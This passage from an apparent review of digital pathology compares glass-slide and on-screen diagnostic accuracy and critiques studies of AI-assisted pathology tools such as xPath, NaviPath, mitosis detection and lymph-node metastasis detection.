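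The effect is larger because atypia is rare. Suppose that 1,000 biopsies include 60 with atypia and 900 benign ones, and that a pathologist recognises half of the atypia. If the pathologist also mistakes 5% of the benign biopsies for atypia, 30 atypia diagnoses are right and 45 are wrong, so 40% are right. If that 5% rises to 8%, 72 are wrong and only 29% are right. These figures are invented, but they show that a small change in how readers judge benign tissue could produce a drop like the one Elmore and colleagues found.

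### Two thousand British cases

*Variation within and between digital pathology and light microscopy* (Snead, Azam and colleagues, 2025) reports the British study in full. *Digital pathology for reporting histopathology samples, including cancer screening samples* (Azam, Tsang and colleagues, 2024) gave a shorter account earlier. The study covered 2,024 cases of breast, gastrointestinal, skin and kidney tissue. Sixteen consultants from six National Health Service laboratories took part, four for each specialty. Each consultant read every case in their specialty once on glass and once on screen, in random order and at least six weeks apart. The researchers added difficult cases until these made up about a fifth of the breast, gastrointestinal and skin sets, and counted all the kidney biopsies as difficult.

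Reviewers compared the reports without knowing whether each came from glass or digital slides. They passed every difference to independent pathologists, who classed it as clinically important if it would have changed the patient's treatment. The pathologists asked a clinician when they were unsure.

The researchers wrote rules for which common disagreements count as important. Confusing a benign mole with a melanoma counts, as does confusing low-grade with high-grade dysplasia (precancerous change) in a bowel polyp. Confusing a grade 1 breast tumour with a grade 3 one counts, but confusing it with a grade 2 one does not. Disagreement about whether a breast biopsy contains atypia usually counts, so the definition still covers the kind of case that caused trouble in the American study.

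Using a statistical model, Snead and colleagues estimated 99.95% agreement between glass and screen (95% confidence interval 99.90 to 99.97), where two reports agreed if they had no clinically important difference. In the paper's raw counts, 7,770 of 8,096 pairs agreed, or 96.0%.

The two figures differ because the model accounts for some cases being harder than others and estimates the chance of agreement for a typical case and a typical pathologist. Most cases are easy, so this chance is close to 100%. The simple share also counts the hard cases, where most disagreements occur.

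*Diagnostic concordance and discordance in digital pathology* (Azam, Miligy and colleagues, 2020) pooled 25 earlier studies and found 98.3% agreement, which the researchers used as their benchmark. The model estimate is above that figure and the simple share is below it. A lower share was to be expected with so many difficult cases, and the researchers had planned for 90%. The simple share is also consistent with the 95.1% to 99.2% reported in four other multi-hospital studies that Azam and colleagues list for comparison.

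The table shows the simple shares by specialty, calculated from the published counts.

| Specialty | Glass agrees with screen | Glass agrees with reference | Screen agrees with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 93.3% | 93.6% | 93.7% |
| Gastrointestinal | 96.1% | 94.1% | 93.4% |
| Skin | 97.6% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Kidney | 98.8% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| All | 96.0% | 95.3% | 95.2% |

The last two columns are the best evidence that reading on screen does not reduce accuracy. Readers made 377 clinically important errors on glass and 390 on screen, a difference in error rate of 0.16 percentage points. If every pair of readings were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3 points in favour of the screen to 0.6 points in favour of glass. The actual interval would be somewhat wider because the same pathologists and cases recur, but a large overall loss of accuracy is unlikely.

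The first column is harder to interpret because no one in this study read a case twice on glass. The 4% of pairs that disagree therefore include some where people would have changed their minds even without switching between glass and digital slides.

The reference diagnosis also has a weakness. When all eight reports on a case agreed, the researchers accepted that diagnosis. Otherwise, the four pathologists who had written the reports met to settle it, using the digital slide and asking for the glass one if they wanted it. An error that all four made on both media would go unnoticed, and a detail visible only on glass might not come up at the meeting. Snead had co-founded a company that develops AI for pathology and had sat on an advisory board at Philips, which made the scanner used for most of the slides.

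### Which findings changed

Breast had the lowest agreement, and cancer screening biopsies did worse than other breast cases. For these the model estimate of agreement between glass and screen was 96.27%, below the benchmark. The screen was probably not to blame, since agreement with the reference was 98.23% on screen and 97.57% on glass. (The discussion in Azam and colleagues gives 99.89% for the screen, but in their results this is the figure for breast and bowel screening combined.)

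Errors were split most unevenly between screen and glass for microinvasion, where a few cancer cells have just broken out of the duct. Pathologists disagreed with the reference about it ten times on screen and four times on glass. In three of the ten, the same pathologist had given the same answer on glass, which leaves seven errors made only on screen and one only on glass. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time, and with dozens of findings to compare, a few such splits are likely. The seven screen-only errors also went in both directions, with four missed invasions and three false alarms.

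Dysplasia in bowel polyps was another concern, because earlier studies had suggested that pathologists overcall it on screen. Readers got the grade wrong 28 times on screen and 21 times on glass. But in 19 of the 28 errors on screen, the reader had graded the dysplasia too low.

Readers had less trouble with very small objects on screen than pathologists had feared. They missed *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, seven times on screen and six times on glass. They also missed one parasite and one viral infection, both on screen. Overlooking calcium deposits caused no errors in breast cases. These numbers are too small to rule out a disadvantage for digital slides on any one finding.

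Unlike the American readers, the British readers had no more trouble with atypia on screen than on glass. They confused benign tissue with a lesion containing atypia 19 times on screen and 20 times on glass, and atypia with DCIS 8 times on screen and 13 times on glass. Other British validation studies of breast biopsies, summarised in *Use of AI Histopathology in Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, found 96% to 99.6% agreement between glass and screen.

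Several things could explain the difference. The British readers specialised in breast pathology, and those new to digital slides had first practised on at least 30 cases. They used standard workstations and in most cases could look at all the slides, including special stains. The American readers had one slide per biopsy, and only 17 of the 87 Mercan and colleagues studied said their colleagues considered them experts in breast pathology.

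The two studies also measure different things. An average over all diagnoses can hide a drop in the share of atypia diagnoses that a panel would confirm. But the British study also counted specific errors, and those counts show no sign of the American effect. The most likely explanation is that borderline breast diagnoses are more prone to error on screen when readers have less expertise, less training or less to look at. Neither study varied these conditions, so we cannot tell which matters most.

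In November 2023, the British results led the UK National Screening Committee to endorse digital slides as an alternative to the microscope for cancer screening, according to Pathology in Practice's *UK NSC endorses digital pathology*. None of the 31 organisations and people who responded to the committee's consultation knew of evidence that contradicted the study.

### Reading time and practice

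The comparison by Mills and colleagues covered five organ systems, including the brain and bladder, and also found similar accuracy. Its three readers had major disagreements with the original diagnosis in 4.8% of cases on glass and 4.4% on screen. Over 510 cases, that is about two fewer per reader on screen, far too few to suggest that the screen is better.

The three readers took an average of four seconds longer per case on screen than on glass, with individual delays ranging from 1.2 to 9.1 seconds. The delay includes the time the computer took to load the case, so the reading itself may have been no slower. The slowest reader's improvement with practice was statistically significant.

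In the British study, pathologists timed themselves from looking at the slides to entering the report. They averaged 4.89 minutes on glass and 5.01 minutes on screen, a seven-second difference that was not significant. After adjusting for the reader, the number of slides, the difficulty of the case and other factors, Snead and colleagues estimated that reading on screen was 1.4 seconds slower (95% confidence interval from 2.4 seconds faster to 5.4 seconds slower). That interval is narrow compared with five minutes, so this is good evidence of equal speed. But the total includes writing the report, which takes the same time on either medium, so the relative difference in viewing time alone could be larger.

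The British readers also became faster on screen during the study, and the American pathologists did too, spending less time on the later cases in their set of 60. But the Americans' agreement with the expert panel did not change significantly over those cases, and in Britain the agreement between glass and screen stayed much the same from batch to batch. Practice therefore seems to improve speed more than accuracy, at least after some initial training.

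### Where the detail gets lost

A pathologist may miss something on a digital slide because of a blurred scan, too few pixels, a poor monitor, the wrong magnification or too little experience. None of the large studies tested these causes separately, so the evidence for each is indirect.

Focus is the most obvious problem. A pathologist at the microscope can refocus to see different depths of the tissue, while an ordinary scan records one layer. In the British study, technicians had to rescan 766 of 7,750 slides, about one in ten, mostly because part of the image was out of focus or the scanner had missed some fatty tissue. They checked every scan at low magnification, and the first pathologist to read a case on screen could ask for a new scan. A laboratory with less careful checks would probably get worse results.

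Scanning resolution has improved. *Validation of diagnostic accuracy using digital slides in routine histopathology* (Fónyad, Krenács and colleagues, 2012) used scans with 0.465 micrometres per pixel. The British scans had 0.25 micrometres per pixel, which gives about three and a half times as many pixels for the same area of tissue. *Helicobacter pylori* is roughly half a micrometre wide, so it would be about one pixel across in the older scans and two in the newer ones. Zooming in beyond the scan's resolution adds no detail, so the American viewer's last step, from the scans' maximum of 40× to 60×, only enlarged the pixels.

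A better viewer cannot restore detail that the scanner missed, even if it saves as much time as the synchronised display that Clarke and colleagues tested. But it can make the problem easier to notice and correct, for example by marking blurred areas and letting the pathologist order a new scan or the glass slide with one click. If the scanner records several focal layers, the viewer can also offer a focus control.

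The monitor limits how much tissue is visible and affects how it looks. The British readers did well with ordinary 27-inch monitors of 2.3 million pixels, as many as the single monitor had in the Leeds display experiment. A small monitor therefore does not necessarily lower accuracy, but contrast and colour may still matter for individual findings. Changing the monitor addresses these limits directly, but the viewing software can also help by making it easier to move between the overview and the details.

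Interface design can more clearly influence how much pathologists magnify a slide. In *Whole slide imaging*, published by the optics society SPIE, Claudia Mello-Thoms reports that pathologists sometimes overlooked very small features on screen, such as eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. Her group found that seeing the same details on screen took twice the microscope's magnification. But zooming in carries a risk, because tissue can look more abnormal when less of its surroundings is visible. Mercan and colleagues found that readers who correctly called a biopsy benign had used an average magnification of 6.6×, while those who gave a benign biopsy a more serious diagnosis had averaged 9.7×. The higher magnification may have misled them, or they may have zoomed in because the tissue already looked suspicious. An experiment that limited or suggested the magnification could distinguish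 between these explanations.

If magnification is part of the cause, a viewer could display the current magnification prominently, keep the surrounding tissue visible and show a reference image of normal tissue at the same scale. Discouraging pathologists from zooming in would be risky, because those who gave atypia too mild a diagnosis had used lower magnification than those who agreed with the panel.

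Unfamiliarity with digital slides may explain some of the remaining doubt. The British readers gave their highest confidence rating to 88.3% of their diagnoses on glass and 87.5% on screen. The abstract of the 2025 report describes this difference as significant, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.053). The difference for routine cases was significant (p = 0.024). The researchers suggest that the microscope's sharper image or the readers' long experience with it could explain the difference. Familiar controls would help pathologists get used to a new viewer faster, but learning how known features look on screen takes practice on cases with settled diagnoses.

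## xPath and NaviPath: checking AI findings on whole slides

To find dividing cells on a digital slide, pathologists have to zoom in until they see only a tiny part of the tissue. At 400× magnification, a microscope shows about 0.16 mm² at a time, an area called a high-power field. A typical slide covers about 100 mm², or more than 600 fields. AI can search all of them and mark suspicious cells, but a pathologist still has to check the marks.

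Two research teams led by Hongyan Gu at the University of California, Los Angeles, built xPath and NaviPath to help pathologists check AI findings on whole slides. Both systems follow the order in which pathologists already examine slides. The xPath team expected this to save time, but pathologists took longer on average with either system than with an ordinary viewer.

### From a suggested grade to a single cell

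xPath helps pathologists grade meningiomas, the most common primary brain tumours in adults. Patients with grade 1 tumours can have surgery or radiotherapy, while those with grade 2 or 3 often need both. Under the World Health Organization's rules, 4 to 19 mitoses (dividing cells) in ten consecutive high-power fields make a tumour grade 2, and 20 or more make it grade 3. A tumour also reaches grade 2 if it invades the brain or has at least three of five other features, such as dead tissue or abnormally crowded cells. Some rare tumour types receive a higher grade automatically.

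Before designing xPath, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2020) interviewed four neuropathologists with an average of 21 years' experience. The neuropathologists described cases of ten or more slides that can take hours to grade. The grading rules also leave room for disagreement because they do not specify which ten fields to count. The neuropathologists were used to checking trainees' findings on a case, so the researchers designed xPath to let them check the AI's findings in the same way.

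The pathologist starts with the suggested grade. The interface lists eight criteria below it with the AI's result for each, and an arrow points to the criterion that decided the grade. A coloured bar shows the status of each criterion: red for present, green for absent, orange for unconfirmed or uncertain, and grey for not applicable.

Clicking the mitotic count brings up small images of the suspected mitoses. Each comes with a probability, a confidence level and a saliency map (a heatmap of the parts of the image that most influenced the AI). Another click opens the same spot on the whole slide, where the pathologist can zoom in and look at the surrounding tissue.

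The pathologist can approve the finding, decline it or mark it as uncertain, and xPath updates the criterion and, if necessary, the grade. For example, if the AI has counted 20 mitoses and suggests grade 3, declining one lowers the count to 19 and the suggested grade to 2, unless another criterion supports grade 3. The pathologist can also overrule a whole criterion without reviewing its evidence.

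For the mitotic count, xPath picks out the block of ten fields with the most mitoses. It also shows the single field with the most, in case a small cluster lies outside that block. This gives all pathologists the same starting point, where they would otherwise choose different areas to count.

The AI detected some criteria more accurately than others. Its F1 score combines the share of its findings that are correct with the share of true features that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The AI scored 0.946 for loss of the tumour's usual whorled pattern and 0.904 for dead tissue. It scored 0.755 for mitoses, the lowest of the four features tested this way. The researchers consider mitoses the most important criterion, so pathologists had good reason to check them.

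### Twelve participants, 32 gradings

The researchers compared xPath with ASAP, an open-source slide viewer, which participants used without AI. Eight of the twelve participants were residents, who are still training as pathologists. Two were fellows, who have finished that training and are specialising, and two were attendings, or senior pathologists. They came from three American medical centres, took part online, and had less than an hour to learn xPath.

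A full meningioma case takes a resident of average experience about an hour, so the researchers made smaller cases by cutting two squares of tissue from a real slide. A pathologist chose squares that contained the features needed for the diagnosis. But these cases had much less tissue to search than a real one, so the AI could save less time.

Each participant graded one case with ASAP and at least one other with xPath. *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2020), a revised text of the paper, lists six participants who graded one case with xPath, five who graded two, and one who graded four. The numbers differed because some participants learned the system and examined its evidence faster than others.

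Participants chose the correct grade in 7 of 12 cases (58%) with the ordinary viewer and in 17 of 20 cases (85%) with xPath. With the ordinary viewer, four of the wrong grades were too low and one was too high. With xPath, all three were too low. The researchers conclude that xPath made grading more accurate, but there are too few cases to be confident. If the systems were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Even that calculation assumes the gradings are independent, although one person contributed four of the 20 made with xPath.

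Participants spent an average of 7 minutes 13 seconds on a case with xPath, 1 minute 17 seconds (22%) longer than with the viewer. The difference was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.050). If the average gives every case equal weight, it probably understates the slowdown for a typical participant, because the faster participants contributed more xPath cases.

Even so, all twelve participants preferred xPath, and they rated it much higher for reducing their workload (5.83 out of 7, against 2.17 for the viewer). The researchers also report that xPath took less effort, but they give its average effort rating as 0.91 on a scale that starts at 1, so at least one of those two numbers must be wrong. Some participants may have found the work easier because they no longer had to hunt for tiny cells. One said that with the ordinary viewer they spent much longer "crawling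 around the slide" in search of mitoses.

### The usual examination, plus the evidence

With the ordinary viewer, participants scanned the slide at low magnification and then concentrated on the criterion that seemed most likely to settle the grade. They kept the evidence in their heads and stopped when they had enough. Gu and colleagues report that participants did the same with xPath, but also clicked through the AI's findings, looked at them on the slide and sometimes overruled them. The researchers believe these extra checks partly explain why participants took longer with xPath. One participant said that some AI findings made them doubt whether a cell was dividing, so they needed to look more closely.

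This account does not fit every participant, however. The researchers attribute all three wrong grades with xPath to overreliance on the AI. These participants had focused mostly on the evidence it reported and missed features it failed to detect. One admitted getting "caught up in looking at the boxes" and forgetting to examine the whole case. Another went only to the areas xPath suggested and, with more time, would have looked at the rest.

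Some participants replaced part of their usual examination with the AI's list, while others worked through both. The researchers do not give separate times for the two groups. If those who did both accounted for most of the delay, the 77-second average understates how long a careful check takes.

The controls may encourage pathologists to stay with the list. They can remove a false positive with one click, but to find a false negative they have to leave the list and search the slide. Participants knew the AI could miss things, and several said they would rather decline a few extra false marks than risk missing a real feature.

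Participants also searched further beyond the AI's findings when the count was close to the threshold for a higher grade. They stopped at a count such as seven mitoses in ten fields, because that is enough for grade 2 and far from the 20 needed for grade 3. When the AI had counted 19, one participant spent additional time searching, found five more mitoses and raised the grade to 3.

### NaviPath: from a region to a field to a cell

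In *Augmenting Pathologists with NaviPath* (2023), Gu, Wang and colleagues focused on the search for mitoses. They first watched six pathology professionals search a slide. The professionals chose where to zoom in by looking for signs such as crowded cells. They slowed down at high magnification, where the tissue has few landmarks and it is easy to get lost.

NaviPath supports each stage of this search. At low magnification, it draws boxes 2.5 mm wide around the regions most worth examining. Double-clicking on one zooms in and shows smaller boxes, each about the size of a high-power field. Inside these are boxes 0.06 mm wide around suspected mitoses. The pathologist then only has to decide whether each marked cell is dividing.

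A number on each box shows its priority. Pathologists can use sliders to choose how much the ranking depends on how crowded the cells are, the AI's estimate of how likely an area is to contain mitoses, or the number of mitoses the AI has detected. Another slider adjusts the AI's sensitivity. Numbered markers at the edge of the screen let pathologists jump to fields outside the current view without dragging the image.

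### Reader alone, reader with AI, and AI alone

Fifteen people from five medical centres in two countries tested NaviPath. Thirteen were residents, one was a fellow and one was an attending. Each searched one slide with an ordinary viewer and a different slide with NaviPath. The six test slides all showed breast tumours from dogs and came from a public collection in which experts had already labelled the mitoses.

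The researchers compared people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone. They measured precision, the share of reported mitoses that matched the expert labels, and recall, the share of labelled mitoses that the person or AI reported.

| Condition | Median precision | Median recall |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Human with AI | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| AI only | 0.69 | 0.56 |

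Participants did significantly better on both measures with NaviPath than alone. They also scored higher than the AI, but that difference was not significant, so the study does not show that their judgement improved on the AI's results. The AI-only scores cover only the areas each participant visited while using NaviPath. Because the AI had recommended most of those areas, they do not measure how many mitoses it missed elsewhere. In a separate test on whole slides, the AI had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.65.

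The researchers call their conclusions about accuracy speculative because few experienced pathologists took part. A specialist who finds more mitoses without help has less to gain from the AI. A pathologist who grades human tumours every day may do better on familiar tissue than these participants did on dog tumours.

The areas that participants visited with NaviPath contained about seven times as many mitoses per field as those they visited without it. Gu and colleagues think this is the main reason for the higher recall, since people tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. If so, much of the benefit came from choosing better areas, and participants might have gained almost as much from the large boxes alone, but the experiment did not test the different kinds of box separately.

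Participants averaged 13 minutes 8 seconds per slide with NaviPath and 10 minutes 27 seconds with the ordinary viewer, a 26% increase that was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). They navigated by hand far less with NaviPath. The median number of sideways movements per slide fell from 95 to 1, and the median number of zooms fell from 37 to 6. Instead, they opened a median of 6 regions, 27 fields and 8 single cells.

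The Leeds researchers had redesigned their viewer to make navigation faster. NaviPath removed most of the manual navigation, but participants finished no sooner, probably because they spent the saved time judging more suspicious cells.

NaviPath also brought more than twice as many labelled mitoses into view per second as the ordinary viewer (0.028 against 0.012), a significant difference that the researchers describe as an improvement in navigation efficiency. But the measure counts every labelled mitosis in the areas a participant visited, even those the participant did not recognise. It shows that the AI picked good areas, which is useful, but not that participants reached a diagnosis faster.

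Participants found the work easier, as they had with xPath. Their average rating of mental effort fell from 5.13 to 2.93 out of 7, and all 15 preferred NaviPath. A pathologist might accept a slower tool if it is less tiring, especially late in a long day. Neither study lasted long enough to show whether less effort leads to fewer mistakes over a whole day's work.

NaviPath also made the participants' routes more alike. On one slide, three people using the ordinary viewer took very different routes, and all of them missed a piece of tissue with many mitoses. Three others stayed mostly within the regions NaviPath suggested, and two of them examined the piece the first three had missed. More similar routes may help pathologists agree more often, though not necessarily on the right answer.

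### When checking evidence adds work

Checking AI findings saves time only if it takes less time than the searching it replaces. In the xPath study, many participants did most of their usual search and then also checked the findings. Participants using NaviPath searched less but had more AI output to judge. Fitting the tool to participants' normal way of working made it easier to use but did not make them faster.

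AI assistance can shorten reading times in other settings. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) reports shorter times when pathologists saw a probability score and a heatmap alongside the slide. That crossover study included 3,824 interpretations, with a four-week washout between conditions. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a median reading time of 76 seconds with AI and 95 seconds without it.

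Reading a single score and heatmap is faster than checking a list of findings one by one. This may be why the breast readers saved time, but their tasks and AI were also different, so the studies do not isolate the effect of the display. A reader who trusts the score without checking it will also finish quickly.

Making the AI more sensitive can add many false marks for the pathologist to check. At its normal setting, NaviPath's AI found 65% of the labelled mitoses, and 70% of its marks were correct. On a slide with 100 mitoses, the pathologist would have about 92 marks to check, 65 of them real. At a setting sensitive enough to find 85% of the mitoses, only 22% of the AI's marks were correct. The pathologist would then have to check about 394 marks to confirm 85 mitoses.

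Finding those 20 additional mitoses would therefore take about 300 more checks, or 15 for each one found. Even at two seconds per check, that would take ten minutes, almost as long as participants spent on a whole slide with the ordinary viewer. Participants still usually chose high sensitivity because they would rather dismiss false marks than miss real mitoses. A pathologist who only needs to confirm that a tumour has passed a threshold may be able to stop much sooner.

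The way evidence is displayed also affects how long it takes to check. NaviPath's users could often judge a marked cell at a glance without opening the closer view, and they rated the marks 6.53 out of 7 for usefulness. They thought the explanation card, which showed the AI's probability and confidence along with a saliency map, took the most effort of all the features. Participants needed time to understand it, although most still found it useful.

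xPath's saliency maps, which sometimes highlighted the wrong part of the image, also confused some users. But one user worked out from a map that the AI had probably mistaken neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, for mitoses. An explanation like this can save time if it helps the pathologist recognise the same error on the next slide, but it only adds work if the pathologist has to puzzle it out for every cell.

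NaviPath's edge markers were less popular than its other features. They took pathologists quickly from one promising field to another, but one participant pointed out that mitoses have to be counted in ten consecutive fields. Jumping away from those fields can make the counting rules harder to follow, even if it helps pathologists find more mitoses.

Some of the extra time may disappear with practice, since participants in both studies were using the system for the first time. Pathologists in the British study of glass and digital slides became faster on screen as they read more cases. Gu's teams did not follow their participants long enough to see whether they would also speed up.

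Part of the added time is the review itself. Before signing the diagnosis, the pathologist has to check any AI finding that decides the grade, but some checks can't change the grade. If the AI reports 40 mitoses in ten fields and the pathologist has confirmed 20, the tumour is grade 3 whether or not the other 20 are real. An interface could save time by showing how many more findings the pathologist needs to confirm, or how many they would have to decline to change the grade.

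The pathologist also needs time to look where the AI has found nothing. Gu and colleagues note that pathologists who examine only the suggested areas may miss what the AI missed, while examining everything saves little work. The xPath study did not record how the additional 77 seconds per case divided between useful checks, unnecessary checks and learning the controls, so we cannot tell how much of that time a better design could save without making the review less thorough.

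### Accept, amend, reject or escalate

Newer agentic systems may give pathologists even more to check. These AI systems choose each step, such as which part of a slide to examine or which program to run, based on what they have found so far. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of such systems, recommends showing the pathologist a summary that links to the relevant image regions and written sources, with a detailed log of the AI's steps available on request.

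The pathologist would then accept, amend, reject or escalate each of the AI's conclusions. The laboratory would record the decision, the reviewer's name, the time, the supporting evidence and any changes. In xPath, by contrast, pathologists can approve or decline individual cells. Reviewing whole conclusions takes fewer clicks, but a pathologist who accepts a grade may not have checked the cells behind it.

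Amending lets the pathologist correct part of a conclusion without discarding the rest. Escalating is for cases that need further review, perhaps by a more experienced colleague. In xPath, declaring a finding uncertain marks it as unresolved but does not send it to anyone.

Lu and colleagues warn that checking every intermediate step could cancel out the time the AI saves. They call for studies that measure how long pathologists take to review new cases with these systems and how well they correct errors. They cite no test of the four controls, and they say no prospective study has yet tested whether the pathology systems they reviewed improve the workflow.

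There is some evidence that pathologists can improve such systems' results. In an experiment with PathAgent, which answers questions about slides, accuracy rose from 56% to 68% when a pathologist intervened. With TissueLab, which combines several analysis tools, accuracy in identifying tumour cells in the colon rose from almost zero to 94.9% after clinicians gave feedback for 10 to 30 minutes.

These experiments tested whether human corrections help the AI, and did not compare ways of presenting its conclusions. Half an hour of feedback may be worthwhile if it improves the results on hundreds of later slides, but it is a long time to spend on a single case. Lu and colleagues also advise against letting corrections change the model without separate validation, so a pathologist may have to reject the same mistake again on the next slide.

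A test of the four controls would have to include cases where the AI is wrong, because clicking "accept" takes the same time and would leave the same laboratory record whether or not the pathologist has looked at the evidence.

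## AI marks, counts and percentages in pathology

A pathologist can check an AI mark around a single cell by looking at the cell. If the AI reports that 35% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the pathologist can only be sure by counting every cell, which takes too long for routine work. Researchers have tested pathologists with both kinds of result, on tasks including counting dividing cells, finding small metastases in lymph nodes and estimating the share of tumour cells. All of these studies compare pathologists' work with and without AI, and none compares different ways of displaying the AI's results.

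### Counting mitoses in preselected fields

The grade of a breast cancer depends partly on its mitotic score. Pathologists count the mitoses in ten high-power fields and give a score of 1 for up to 7 mitoses, 2 for 8 to 15, and 3 for 16 or more. *Accuracy and efficiency of an artificial intelligence tool when counting breast mitoses* (Pantanowitz, Hartman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether AI helps with the counting. The 24 readers, half of them residents, worked at medical centres in Pittsburgh and Seoul.

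Each reader judged 140 fields with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI marked suspected mitoses with green boxes, which the reader accepted or rejected. Without AI, readers clicked on the mitoses they found. For the reference standard, the researchers counted a cell as a mitosis if at least four of seven other pathologists had marked it.

With AI, the median time per field fell from 36 seconds to 26, and accuracy rose from 43.9% to 55.2%. Accuracy here is the number of correctly marked mitoses divided by the total of correct marks, false marks and misses. The figures look low because they leave out the cells that readers rightly ignored. By the more usual measures, readers found 61% of the mitoses without AI and 73% with it, and the share of their marks that were correct rose from 61% to 70%.

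The effect of AI on reading time varied greatly with experience. With AI, the median time fell from 44 seconds to 16 for the six fellows and from 33 to 30 for the six board-certified pathologists, but rose from 22 to 29.5 for the four fourth-year residents. With so few people in each group, one or two unusual readers could account for these differences. Still, the board-certified pathologists gained more in accuracy, which rose from 43.1% to 55.2%, than in speed.

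A box around a cell makes checking easy, but readers did not always reject the AI's mistakes. Only 13 of the 24 marked fewer false mitoses with AI than without it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which experts failed to reject a significant number of false mitosis labels that researchers had planted.

### Finding the region to count

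A pathologist can look over a single high-power field in seconds, so any cells the AI missed are in view along with the ones it marked. On a whole slide, the pathologist has to find the tumour and then the hotspot, the region with the most mitoses, before starting to count.

The choice of region can change the score even when pathologists agree about every cell. A pathologist who counts 7 mitoses in one part of a tumour scores it 1, while a colleague who counts 16 in another part scores it 3. Preselected fields remove this source of disagreement and the time spent searching. This may be why the readers in the 2020 study were faster with AI, while people using xPath and NaviPath, who had to search as well as judge, took longer.

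Simmat, Guichard and colleagues (2025) included the search for an area to count in *Evaluating AI-Based Mitosis Detection for Breast Carcinoma in Digital Pathology*. They took 50 specimens at random from the routine work of Bicêtre Hospital, near Paris. Their AI locates the tumour, marks suspected mitoses and highlights the most promising regions of 2 mm² on the whole slide. Two junior pathologists scored every slide with and without the AI, several weeks apart, and could count wherever they liked. Three experts set the reference scores and met to settle the 17 slides on which they had initially disagreed.

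With AI, the share of correct scores rose from 62% to 76% for one pathologist and from 64% to 78% for the other, or seven more slides each. One changed 8 scores and the other 10, so at most one score between them can have gone from right to wrong. Based on the published percentages, the whole gain came from slides with a reference score of 2 or 3. Correct readings rose from 1 to 6 out of 18 on score 2 slides, and from 7 to 16 out of 24 on score 3 slides. On score 1 slides, the two pathologists were right in 55 of 58 readings both with and without AI. The errors on score 3 slides must all have been scores that were too low, which happens when a pathologist counts in the wrong place or misses mitoses.

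The two pathologists counted in overlapping regions on 44% of slides without AI and 60% with it. When they could see the AI's hotspots, one pathologist's regions overlapped with them on 80% of slides and the other's on 90%, compared with 46% and 62% when they couldn't. Simmat and colleagues conclude that the AI helped mainly by pointing to the same hotspots every time.

The AI's performance on single cells makes this plausible. In an earlier test on slides from the same hospital, it found 44% of the mitoses, and only 28% of its marks were correct. An AI that misses half the mitoses in every region can still rank the regions correctly, because the region with the most mitoses still gets the most marks. But the marks may also have helped by drawing attention to cells the pathologists would have overlooked. Like the NaviPath experiment, the study did not test the regions and the marks separately.

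With the AI, overlap between the two pathologists' hotspot regions rose from 32% to 60% on small biopsies, but only from 56% to 60% on large surgical specimens. The researchers had expected the AI to help most with locating the hotspot on the surgical specimens, where there is more tissue to search. Accuracy, however, improved slightly more on the surgical specimens, from 66% to 82%, than on the biopsies, from 60% to 72%.

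Simmat and colleagues report no reading times, so the study does not show whether the AI saved any work. It may not have, because it made about three false marks for every correct one. The researchers warn that false marks could clutter the screen. The study also tested only two junior pathologists from one hospital, which is weak evidence of how much specialists would gain. In both mitosis studies, some of the researchers worked for the company that developed the AI.

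### Small metastases in lymph nodes

A pathologist checking a lymph node only has to decide whether it contains any cancer, but the cancer may be very small. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which pathologists used AI for real diagnoses. The trial, CONFIDENT-B, took place at the University Medical Center Utrecht and covered sentinel nodes, the first lymph nodes that fluid from a breast tumour reaches.

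The AI outlined suspicious tissue in red, orange or yellow, with red for the highest probability. Pathologists examined 100 specimens with these outlines and 90 without them. If they found no metastasis on the ordinary slides, the laboratory made immunostains, on which tumour cells are much easier to see. The immunostains protected the patients and let the researchers see what the pathologists had missed. The number of false alarms is unknown because nobody ran a further test when a pathologist reported a metastasis.

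Pathologists found 60% of the metastases on the ordinary slides when they used AI and 55.9% when they didn't. Most of the difference doesn't show in these totals because the two groups contained metastases of different sizes.

| Size of metastasis | Pathologist without AI | Pathologist with AI | AI alone, same cases as pathologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated tumour cells (up to 0.2 mm) | 0 of 7 | 3 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
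| Micrometastases (under 2 mm) | 7 of 14 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Macrometastases (2 mm or more) | 12 of 13 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All | 19 of 34 | 15 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

Large metastases are easy to find, and 13 of the 17 were in the group without AI. If both groups had matched the trial's overall mix of sizes, the same detection rates for each size would give about 70% detected with AI and 47% without. Finding micrometastases matters most, since they usually affect treatment and pathologists often miss them. But the difference in detecting them is based on 24 cases and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

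The trial's main aim was to reduce the use of immunostains, which cost about €25 each. After adjusting for metastasis size, van Dooijeweert and colleagues found that pathologists with AI were 32% less likely to need a stain to detect a metastasis (95% confidence interval 12% to 65%). Without the adjustment, the proportions were almost the same, at 40% with AI and 44% without.

### How much time the outlines saved

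Pathologists took an average of 3 minutes 41 seconds to examine the ordinary slides of a specimen with AI and 6 minutes 4 seconds without it (p = 0.028). The specimens timed with AI also had more slides, an average of 11.7 compared with 7.5. That works out at about 19 seconds per slide with AI and 49 without.

The evidence for this apparently large saving is thin. A researcher with a stopwatch sat beside each pathologist and timed only 27 specimens, 15 with AI and 12 without. One pathologist read 23 of the specimens, so the result mostly describes one person. The other read three with AI and one without, and if that pathologist happened to be fast, some of that speed would be wrongly attributed to the AI.

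The researchers also did not randomise the specimens. They alternated every two weeks between working with and without AI because the pathologists considered switching from case to case impractical. The pathologists knew that the immunostain would reveal anything they missed. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues write that without the immunostain to rely on, pathologists might look at the ordinary slides more carefully, which would reduce the time saved.

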